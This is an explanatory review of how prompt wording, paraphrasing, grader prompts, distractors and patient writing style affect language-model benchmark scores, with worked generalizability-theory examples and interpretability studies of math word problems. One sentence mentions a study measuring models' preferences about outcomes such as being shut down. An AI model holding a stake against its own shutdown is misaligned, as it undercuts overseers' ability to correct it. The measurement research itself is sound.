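The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Their 12 templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. They scored the results in the usual way, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each model's written answer with the correct one.

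On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge graded its written answers, its accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Probability scoring can go wrong when a template leads a model to begin its answer with "The answer is". The software then compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at a point where the model was not about to write any of them.

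The table shows how consistently the four open models ranked across the templates, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation between the orders. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Agreement, probability scoring | Agreement, graded for meaning | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
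|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

A grader that understands language is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) adds evidence that strict scoring rejects good answers. It used 24 random templates per condition and scored every answer both strictly and by content. Human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only content scoring accepted.

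The argument works very well for ARC and less well for the graduate-level questions in GPQA. Grading for meaning left the GPQA rankings only moderately stable, and nearly half of Gemma-2's marks depended on the template. Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of these questions, and a change of template can easily change a guess. Probability scoring also takes a model's answer before it has written anything, so on the multiple-choice benchmarks the comparison changed both how answers were graded and whether the model could write first. Some of the added stability may come from letting the model write.

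### Rewording the questions themselves

Hua and colleagues kept the text of each question the same, but rewording it tests reading more directly. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, 28 did worse, five did about the same and one did better. Individual models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the original and paraphrased wordings.

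The rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a drop of a few points rarely reorders models so far apart. Six models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. They may have picked the same option every time, which would make their answers perfectly consistent under any rewording.

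The scores may be lower because the models had memorised the original questions, because they struggled with the new sentences, or because the paraphrases were worse questions. The last is a serious possibility for HellaSwag, where each item is an unfinished passage with four possible continuations. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments when paraphrasing, and completing the passage could leave it with no correct continuation. They left manual checking of the paraphrases to future work.

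Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care with their paraphrases. They discarded those too close to the original question, then used two language models to remove any that changed its meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, and agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the benchmark. The 13 models tested wrote free-form answers, so probability scoring cannot explain the results.

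Average scores mostly moved by 0 to 5 points. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K problems and 89.7% on average across all wordings. When Faghih and colleagues took its most common result for each problem, the score was 93.6%, so most of the drop came from occasional failures on problems it usually solved. Weaker models were less stable. The largest changes in answers could occur with the smallest change in score. Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same score on TruthfulQA before and after a majority vote across wordings, but its result changed on 23% of the questions.

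Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model that answers a question correctly in one wording has the knowledge but cannot always retrieve it. The model may also have been lucky, since every extra wording gives it another chance to get the answer right. The researchers turned off random sampling, but any change to the prompt can still change the model's answer when two options are nearly tied, as made-up words did in the experiments with irrelevant text. To show that a new wording caused a misreading, a researcher would have to compare its effect with that of a similar-sized change to the prompt that kept the original wording.

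### Where recent models stand

Rewording questions still changes the average scores of recent models, usually by up to six points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5, both since overtaken by newer models, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. With the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase on each benchmark, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on average and Claude lost 0.4. Typos, missing words and odd spacing lowered scores more, by 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may replace unusual phrasing with wording that is easier for other models to process.

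A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although even a swap between two adjacent models counts. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only a little, cutting its drop in score on the most harmful word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found almost no effect from changing the instructions alone. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, given a plain request, a detailed method combined with an expert persona, or an order to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, but the scores of two small models, which were between 56% and 64%, did not differ significantly between instructions either.

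Prompt format can still make a test result misleading. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 53.9% right on a yes-or-no task about contract clauses when the prompt contained worked examples, and 92.9% when it did not. With the examples, it answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, so the lower score is almost useless as a measure of how well it reads contracts. Removing examples is a bigger change than rewording, but an evaluator who used only the benchmark's standard prompt would have concluded that the model barely beat guessing. Requiring structured output, such as a data file, seems less risky now. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites work by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick that found little or no loss of performance in most closed models.

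### The grader as a second reader

When a model grades answers by their meaning, the scores also depend on how well that model comprehends its own instructions and the answers. The judge's task was fairly easy in Hua and colleagues' experiment because it was given the correct answer, and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini hardly changed the results. Deciding whether an answer is harmful requires much more interpretation.

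In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Some prompts had the judge assess the response claim by claim and others as a whole, and some of each kind cast the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

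DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Rewording the prompt while keeping both planned factors fixed produced a mean swing of 10.8 points. The factors themselves changed the average rate by only 2.9 and 1.5 points.

These figures are not quite comparable. The 10.8 is the gap between the highest and lowest of three wordings in the combination where that gap was largest, while the other two are differences between averages. Averaged over all the models and combinations, Zhang's rates are 11.0% for the first set of wordings, 8.5% for the second and 17.0% for the third. The highest and lowest of these averages differ by 8.5 points, which is still about three times the larger planned effect, so the finding holds. However, the wordings may not have been equivalent, because some prompts in the third set called the judge a "seasoned content safety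 specialist" and mentioned "detailed rubrics", which could reasonably make it stricter.

Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose measured rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. They make up a quarter of the test, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points separating the strictest and most lenient prompts. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points. People could easily disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, and no human labelled the responses, so we can't tell which prompt was most accurate. Replacing the judge with multiple-choice questions would also affect the scores. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that this choice of format moved scores on the same items by roughly 5 to 20 points.

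### How many wordings to test

*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational measurement, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores and uses the estimates to plan a better test. In this invented example, one model answers four questions under three instruction wordings. The figures are percentage success rates over many attempts.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average |
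|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 95 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The questions' averages differ from the overall average of 60 by 30, 10, −10 and −30 points, and the mean square of these differences is 500. For the wordings, the differences are 10, 0 and −10, and their mean square is 67. The rest of the variance is interaction, meaning that a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others. For example, question 3 is 10 points harder than average and wording B is average, so we would expect a success rate of 50%. The actual rate is 70%, so the interaction is +20. The mean square of all 12 interactions is 138. Of the total variance of 704, the questions account for 71%, the wordings for 9% and the interaction for 20%.

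Planning a larger test requires estimates for all the questions and wordings that the evaluator might have used. In a table this small, the interaction also affects the averages, and correcting for it gives variances of 575 for questions ($\sigma_i^2$), 31 for wordings ($\sigma_w^2$) and 275 for the interaction ($\sigma_{iw}^2$). With $n_i$ questions and $n_w$ wordings, the standard error of the model's score is

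$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w}}.$$

With 500 questions and one wording, this is 5.7 points. Using 10,000 questions lowers it only to 5.6, but using ten wordings with the original 500 questions lowers it to 2.1. Adding questions averages out the interaction, but it cannot remove the effect of a wording that all the questions share. A single wording could therefore be enough for a test with a large interaction but no general wording effect.

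The formula also helps explain why paraphrased benchmarks have such stable averages. Lunardi et al. and Faghih et al. paraphrased each question separately, so no single wording affected the whole test, and many of the gains and losses cancelled out. The average can still drop if the paraphrases have something in common, such as being absent from the training data.

Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in their results into two parts, one for differences between questions and one for changes within a question. The second part was more than 25% of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. It combines the general effect of each change, the interaction between the change and the question, and, because they ran each test once, any random variation in the model's answers. Since these effects aren't separated, the second part's share of the variance can't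 show how many wordings a test needs.

Comparing models requires a different calculation, because a wording matters to the ranking only if it favours some models over others. If $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between the models' true averages and $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is the variance from the interaction of model and wording, the reliability of a very long test is

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mw}^2/n_w}.$$

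Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a common target. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, one wording gives a reliability of 0.80. If that standard deviation is only 3 points, one wording gives 0.26, and reaching 0.80 takes 12 wordings. The calculation assumes that the wordings are a sample of all equally acceptable wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models as raters, accepts only wordings that convey the same rubric, scale and descriptors.

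Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the same algebra to graders, using 350,000 judgments by language models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the reliability of a single grader could not exceed 0.60 however many questions the test had. Leaving out three graders that few people would choose today raised the limit to 0.80. Better instructions helped more than a larger panel. Switching from a generic rubric to MT-Bench's own template, with a 1–10 scale and reference answers, cut the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

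The number of wordings or formats needed also depends on what the test measures. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about outcomes such as being shut down, using five prompt formats that included forced choices and exchange rates. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. But Hung measured preferences, the formats differed far more than paraphrases do, and three of the eight models gave too few usable answers to include. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), by contrast, attributes little of the variance in its results to the choice among three common prompting strategies.

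Reliability estimates can be very imprecise when a study includes only a few models. Gringras used six models and four benchmarks to calculate a reliability of 0.25 for an overall safety score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

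## Medical exam questions with added or casual patient detail

A doctor has to work out which details in a patient's account matter. Someone with chest pain may also mention an old knee injury, a recent holiday and a neighbour's heart attack. There is a good case that ignoring irrelevant detail is part of the target skill in medicine, whereas in a maths problem such detail seems to get in the way of measuring the target skill.

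Medical exams do little to test whether a model can work with irrelevant, informal or incomplete patient information. A typical licensing question is a *vignette*, a paragraph giving the patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results in medical language, followed by a question and several options. Nearly every detail has a purpose. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of a Spanish exam, counts unnecessary information as a flaw. Alaa and colleagues found that real hospital notes contain far more medical concepts than the vignettes in MedQA, a benchmark built from US licensing questions, and that many of those concepts are irrelevant to the decision being made. Patients also use everyday words and leave things out. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that at a first appointment, the doctor has to ask questions and order tests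 to get facts that an exam provides.

### Jokes, relatives and pets

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., 2025) introduced MedDistractQA, a benchmark that adds an irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. GPT-4o wrote each sentence to include a medical term from one of the wrong options. In one version, the term had a non-medical meaning ("The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer"). In the other, it applied to a relative or pet, for example, instead of the patient.

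Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the version. The average drop was about 4% for proprietary models and 11% for general open ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

Vishwanath and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write sentences with no clinical value, but they don't mention having clinicians check the results. A remark about a zodiac sign can hardly change the correct diagnosis, but a mention of a relative's illness sometimes can, because it may be family history. They also say that models lack clinicians' ability to filter information, but report no results from clinicians on the altered questions.

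GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it made some of the errors because it treated irrelevant details as exam clues. One question asked which type of virus had given a boy a urinary infection, and the added sentence compared the plot of a mystery novel to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that its candidate virus doesn't usually cause such infections. It interpreted the sentence as a joke but still treated it as a deliberate clue from the examiner, which is reasonable in an exam but would be dangerous in a clinic.

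Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the distractors harder in *EXCISE*. They had a language model write eight for each wrong option, then kept the one that misled that model most. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on each type of distractor. Hong and colleagues also tried sentences that pointed to the *correct* option. Four models averaged 78.5% with these sentences, about 65% with no added sentence, and 40.8% with sentences that pointed to a wrong option. The models evidently used the sentences as clues, since clutter alone would not have raised their scores. One model called a remark about an aunt's parrot a red herring but still based its answer on it.

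Two PhD students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of these questions and found none in which the distractor changed the correct answer. If they were right, the distractor probably changes the answer in fewer than 3% of the questions, which is too few to explain the drops.

### What clinicians have to ignore

If ignoring irrelevant details is part of the target skill, a model misled by a remark about a parrot has failed at part of medicine, and a test without distractors doesn't measure that part. But remarks about parrots are not typical of what clinicians ignore. Much of that information is about the patient, such as an old injury or a slightly abnormal result from years ago.

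Test-writers avoid details of this kind because they might change the correct answer. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), which also generates distractors automatically, requires that the added sentence not directly involve the patient, since this could interfere with the diagnosis. Details that are less likely to change the correct answer also take less clinical judgement to ignore.

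Old medical reports are a more realistic kind of irrelevant detail. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models a chest X-ray along with up to five earlier reports on unrelated body parts or findings. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while general-purpose open models were more affected.

### Patient messages in a different style

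*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the way patients write affects the advice they get. The study used 61 simulated cancer patient cases with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, and changed each in nine ways. Simple code added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in upper or lower case. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful.

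Four models, including GPT-4, then replied to the patients. Llama-3-8B extracted each reply's advice on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The models had no answer options to choose from, so exam technique cannot explain the results.

Gourabathina and colleagues reran the original messages to measure how often the advice changed without a rewrite, and subtracted this noise floor from their results. Advice about managing at home changed 5 to 13 percentage points more often after a rewrite, and the colourful tone had the largest effect. Models also wrongly switched to recommending home care about 2 to 6 points more often. The researchers judged these errors against clinicians' answers, which covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

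This error rate counts only changes towards recommending less care. Overall accuracy did not change, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the advice was unstable, but weaker evidence that casual writing leads to undertreatment.

Typos and capital letters don't change the correct advice, but changes of tone may. Gourabathina and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand, and their later dataset, MedPerturb, includes the tone instructions, which required Llama-3-8B to add words like "possibly" and "maybe" to sound uncertain, and "really" and "very" to sound colourful. A patient who reports "maybe" having chest pain has said something different from one who reports having it. However, stronger words should make a symptom more worrying, so they would not explain a shift in advice towards less care.

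On 1,333 exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every change. Oddly, putting the text in lower case lowered accuracy about as much as swapping the patient's gender. Some other difference between the original and altered runs could have caused part of the drop.

### Medical students reading the same texts

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline. Thirty-six medical students answered the same three questions about 800 original and altered texts. Three students read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case. According to the paper, changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

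That conclusion rests on *mutual information*, a measure of how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. It is a poor measure of stability here because it is always low when someone gives nearly the same answer to every case. For example, a model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes its advice after a rewrite would have a mutual information of 0.10 (using natural logarithms). Students who recommend home care in half of the cases and change a fifth of their answers would score higher, at 0.19, though their advice is less stable. The models in the study almost never recommended home care, so they would have scored low even if their advice had been perfectly stable.

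When GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation and then summarised it, the students changed their advice more than the models did. The students recommended home care over 30% more often than they did for the original vignettes. The researchers think the summaries may have left out symptoms, in which case the students may have been right to change their advice.

### Removing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the vignettes unchanged. A clinician then checked whether the new option was the right choice, and the final test included 68 of the questions.

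On those questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so the drops suggest the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

The questions read the same apart from the new option, but they require different reasoning. Licensing questions usually ask for the *best* answer, and a wrong option can be a reasonable second choice. NBME (2003), the guidelines of the American medical examiners' board, requires options to be absolutely true or false only in true/false questions. To choose "none", a test-taker has to reject every remaining option outright instead of comparing them. This is probably why the clinician who checked the questions left out so many of them.

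Guessing also affects scores. Someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70%. If they never guess "none", they will score 60% on the altered questions with the same medical knowledge. Doctors might also do worse on these questions, but no doctors took the test.

The wording of the new option has a large effect. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct options from difficult cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and put a new option in their place. GPT-5.2 chose the new option about half of the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues think pattern matching cannot fully explain this, and suspect that training models to be helpful makes them reluctant to abstain.

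These options do not mean the same thing, though. A model that knows the right treatment and sees that it is missing would be wrong to choose "I don't know". Guo and colleagues also do not report having clinicians check the altered questions. If a third of those questions still had an acceptable answer among the remaining options, even a perfect test-taker would choose "None of the Above" only two-thirds of the time.

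### Current models on real cases

The best evidence on current models comes from Xia (2026), *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*. Xia took 400 cases from a Shanghai hospital and produced six versions of each: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically literate. Every case had a fixed list of facts, such as when the symptoms began and which symptoms were absent, and Xia rejected any rewrite that departed from it. This check guards against changes to the facts better than an instruction to change only the tone.

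Accuracy in Chinese ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% across the six styles for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The results in English were similar.

Stricter scoring would have made the models look worse on the poorly educated style. When Xia measured the share of key terms from the fact lists that appeared in the output, it fell from 37.1% for the neutral style to 30.3% for the poorly educated one. Most of the drop came from the main symptom, because the models tended to repeat the patient's words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest", instead of using the medical term.

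Xia's results do not rule out the problems in the earlier studies. Xia used cases of 35 common conditions with typical symptoms, and the best models already scored close to 100%. Xia tested diagnosis, whereas the larger changes in Gourabathina and colleagues' Reddit and cancer cases were in advice. Xia also gave the models all the facts at once. In a conversation, a patient's way of speaking can affect what the model asks next, and Xia cites a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which communication style changed the advice.

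### Separate scores for tidy and realistic text

Alaa and colleagues argue that hospitals should check a medical benchmark against their own records before anyone uses its scores to support claims about care. To show how, they matched each MedQA question with ten hospital cases in which the doctor's plan included the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the hospital cases. It got 29% of the cases right when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, so success on an exam question barely predicted success on the matching cases.

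Clutter in the notes is only one possible explanation for the gap. The hospital cases also had no answer options, GPT-4 often gave no answer, and two patients with the same diagnosis can differ in most other ways. The comparison shows that the exam score did not support a claim about patient care, but it does not show how much of the gap came from difficulty reading the notes.

Evaluators should therefore report separate scores for clean vignettes and realistic text, using the same cases and answer format for both. The clean score supports claims about medical knowledge and reasoning when someone else has already selected the facts, while the realistic score supports claims about working from what patients and hospitals write. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* similarly recommends that vignette studies of symptom checkers measure isolated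 aspects of accuracy and that researchers be cautious when comparing them with clinical trials.

Suppose one model scores 90% on clean vignettes and 70% on patients' messages, while another scores 80% and 78%. The first is the better choice for doctors who type in their own summaries, and the second is better for a service that answers patients directly. Their averages, 80% and 79%, would hide this difference. The realistic text should also come from the intended setting, because a model that ignores jokes about parrots added to a question may still be misled by an old scan report.

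## Scoring the formulation of a problem apart from its calculation

Evaluators can also give separate scores to the steps within a single question. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models could identify the calculation a word problem calls for and whether they could carry it out. When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they failed more often at carrying out the calculation than at identifying it.

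### Four versions of a wage problem

Cheng and colleagues call the two steps abstract formulation and arithmetic computation. They tested each problem in four ways, shown here (slightly reworded) for a woman who earns \$12 an hour and works for 50 minutes:

| Condition | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Weng earns \$12 an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes? | 10 |
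| Bare arithmetic | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Expression with numbers | Same as the original | 12 × (50/60) |
| Expression with symbols | Weng earns *x* dollars an hour. How much does she earn in *y* minutes? | *x* × (*y*/60) |

The models were Llama-3 versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 versions with 3 to 32 billion. On GSM8K, they made fewer errors in both expression conditions than in bare arithmetic, but they still made many. The 8B Llama wrote the right symbolic expression for only 45.7% of the problems, and the 32B Qwen for 76.8%.

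Cheng and colleagues then let the models reason in writing first. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Condition | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Expression with symbols | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

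Written reasoning thus seems to help mainly with calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also separated planning from execution and found that much of the benefit came from execution.

However, the bare arithmetic condition was hard on GSM8K, where problems take two to eight steps and a model that couldn't write before answering had to evaluate a long expression without intermediate steps. On SVAMP, whose problems need only one operation, even the 1B and 3B Llamas did well at bare arithmetic, often better than at writing the expression. Whether formulation or calculation limits a model therefore depends on the number of operations and on whether the model can write before it answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors may also explain why models do worse on altered versions of GSM8K, but such errors could account only for the small drops when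 the numbers are changed, not for the large drops when an irrelevant clause is added.

Formulation matters more for models that do reason in writing, at least on hard problems. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as stories, for example by turning three unknown integers into the settings of three components in an energy system. GPT-5's score on the 30 problems of a 2025 competition fell from 90% to 80%, and to 66.7% when the stories also hid some conditions in small sub-problems. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors of three other models, and about 80% were wrong formulations. But they counted only errors on problems that the model had solved in the original form, which removed most of the cases where the mathematics itself was too hard.

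### Swapping the operation inside the model

Scores on separate sub-tasks don't show that a model goes through the same steps when it answers the original problem. Cheng and colleagues used *activation patching* to look for these steps inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3 8B), and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. They ran the model on one problem, copied its activations at one layer, and pasted them into the same layer while the model processed a different problem. They then checked how the answer changed.

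Suppose one story calls for 5 + 3 and another calls for 11 − 7. When the researchers copied activations from the first story into the model's run on the second at layer 13 or 14, the model became more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7. The activations had therefore carried over the addition but not the numbers. From layer 15 they carried over the numbers too, and 18 became less likely. By layer 18 the model answered 8, the answer to the first story.

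The operation also carried over from problems with letters instead of numbers. Pasting activations from an *x* − *y* story into a 5 + 3 story pushed the answer towards 2, even when the stories had nothing else in common. This is good evidence that the model selects an operation before it computes, in a form that doesn't depend much on the wording. But Cheng and colleagues tested only simple problems with one or two operations, and they left Llama-3 8B out of the two-operation part because it solved so few of those problems (16.5%). The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a model plans a six-step solution.

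*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) extended the analysis to the GSM-Symbolic problems with a larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3.3 70B. It identified four stages: the model drops the surface details of the story by layer 22, plans the operations by layer 36, fills in the numbers by layer 40, and computes the answer in the remaining layers.

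When an irrelevant clause led the model to a wrong answer, Qu and Gomes traced the failure to the planning stage. Strengthening some of the components active at that stage fixed about half of the failures. This doesn't settle whether the model misread the clause, because a cooperative reader who decides that the five small kiwis shouldn't count would also plan an extra subtraction.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that small Llama-3 models use many of the same late-layer neurons for an arithmetic problem whether it appears in symbols, a story or code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The successful run used the same numbers and reached the right answer, so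 the copied activations could have corrected either a misreading or a miscalculation.

### Reading and planning within the formulation

Formulating a problem takes more than reading it. To write 12 × (50/60), a model has to understand the sentences, know that an hour has 60 minutes, and see that pay is proportional to time. A model that writes 12 × 50 may have overlooked the word "minutes" or may not know how to convert the units, and it gets the same formulation score either way.

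Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, split the process into reading, planning and calculation. For each step they took a feature that is known to make problems harder for children, and generated 500 pairs of problems that differed in that feature:

- **Reading:** Alice has 5 apples, and the question is how many Bob has. One version states that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, and the other that Alice has 3 more than Bob. Children find the second harder, because "more" suggests addition.
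- **Planning:** One version compares Alice's apples with Bob's. In the other, Alice gives some of her apples away. The arithmetic is the same, but children find comparisons harder.
- **Calculation:** The text is the same in both versions, but only one requires carrying a digit from one column to the next.

They tested 12 models, nearly all both with and without written reasoning, which gave 23 tests of each feature. The models did significantly worse on the harder wording in 20 tests and on the comparison problems in 21. Carrying made a significant difference in only one. With written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.4% on the harder wording and from 99.2% to 91.4% on comparison problems, but it was 99.6% both with and without carrying.

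The reading test separates reading from reasoning more cleanly than a formulation score does, because it changes only one sentence and keeps the relation the same. A reader still has to reverse "Alice has 3 more than Bob" before subtracting, which some would call reasoning. The wording effect appeared even while the researchers were preparing the problems. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar, it sometimes changed the harder wording into the easier one, so they had to filter those problems out.

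Written reasoning usually made the wording effect larger. For the 13B LLaMA2 chat model, the effect grew from 4.6 to 38.4 points. But without written reasoning, this model solved only 16.4% of the problems with the easier wording, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

The calculation test could hardly have shown an effect of carrying, because many of the models scored above 95% with and without it. The weakest models may still find carrying harder, as children do. When they answered directly, the four smallest LLaMA2 models scored 5 to 7 points lower on problems with carrying, although at most one of these drops remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

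### When the same problems are hard at both steps

An analyst who has scores for the whole problem and for one step may be tempted to work out the other by division, as in the formula that multiplies reading by solving. As before, this works only if failures at the two steps are independent, and long problems tend to be harder at both. In this invented test, failures are independent among the short problems and among the long ones, but not in the test as a whole:

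| Problems | Number | Formulated correctly | Calculated correctly from a given expression | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Long | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 50 | 44 |

Suppose the analyst knows only that the model solved 44% of the problems and got 50% of the calculations right. The analyst divides 44 by 50 and estimates that the model formulated 88% of the problems correctly. The analyst therefore blames arithmetic for most of the failures and gives the model a calculator. The score rises only to 70%, because the model had formulated 30% of the problems incorrectly.

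Knowing both sub-scores would not determine the overall score either. If $F$ is the share of problems formulated correctly and $C$ the share calculated correctly, and a problem requires both steps, then

$$F + C - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{correct}) \;\le\; \min(F, C).$$

If a model scores 70% on formulation and 50% on calculation, it could solve between 20% of the problems, if the failures overlap as little as possible, and 50%, if they overlap as much as possible. The analyst has to record both results for every problem to find out how much they overlap.

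These limits matter for a study that seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. In *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) gave 35 mostly small models 40 problems from GSM8K and 40 from Brazil's university entrance exam, both as text and as ready-made equations. On average, the models solved 52.0% of the GSM8K problems as text and 70.5% as equations. For the entrance exam, the figures were 26.6% and 54.5%. Calais and colleagues concluded that small models struggle much more with interpreting text than with solving equations.

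But solving the text version *includes* solving the equation, so its score would be lower even if the two steps were equally hard. Dividing 52.0 by 70.5 gives a formulation rate of 74% on GSM8K, slightly higher than the 70.5% for equations. If models tend to fail both steps on the same problems, the true rate is lower, and the limits above allow anything from 52% to 81.5%. The averages therefore can't show which step was harder. As Calais and colleagues acknowledge, the equations also gave the models some of the mathematics, such as the formula for the area of a circle.

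### Difficulties that a sub-task adds

Llama-3 8B solved more GSM8K problems than it formulated correctly, although a model should need to formulate a problem to solve it. Written reasoning raised its score on the original problems by 64.8 points, so it solved at least 64.8% of them. With written reasoning, it wrote the right symbolic expression for only 56.7%. So on at least 8% of the problems, it solved the original but failed the formulation test.

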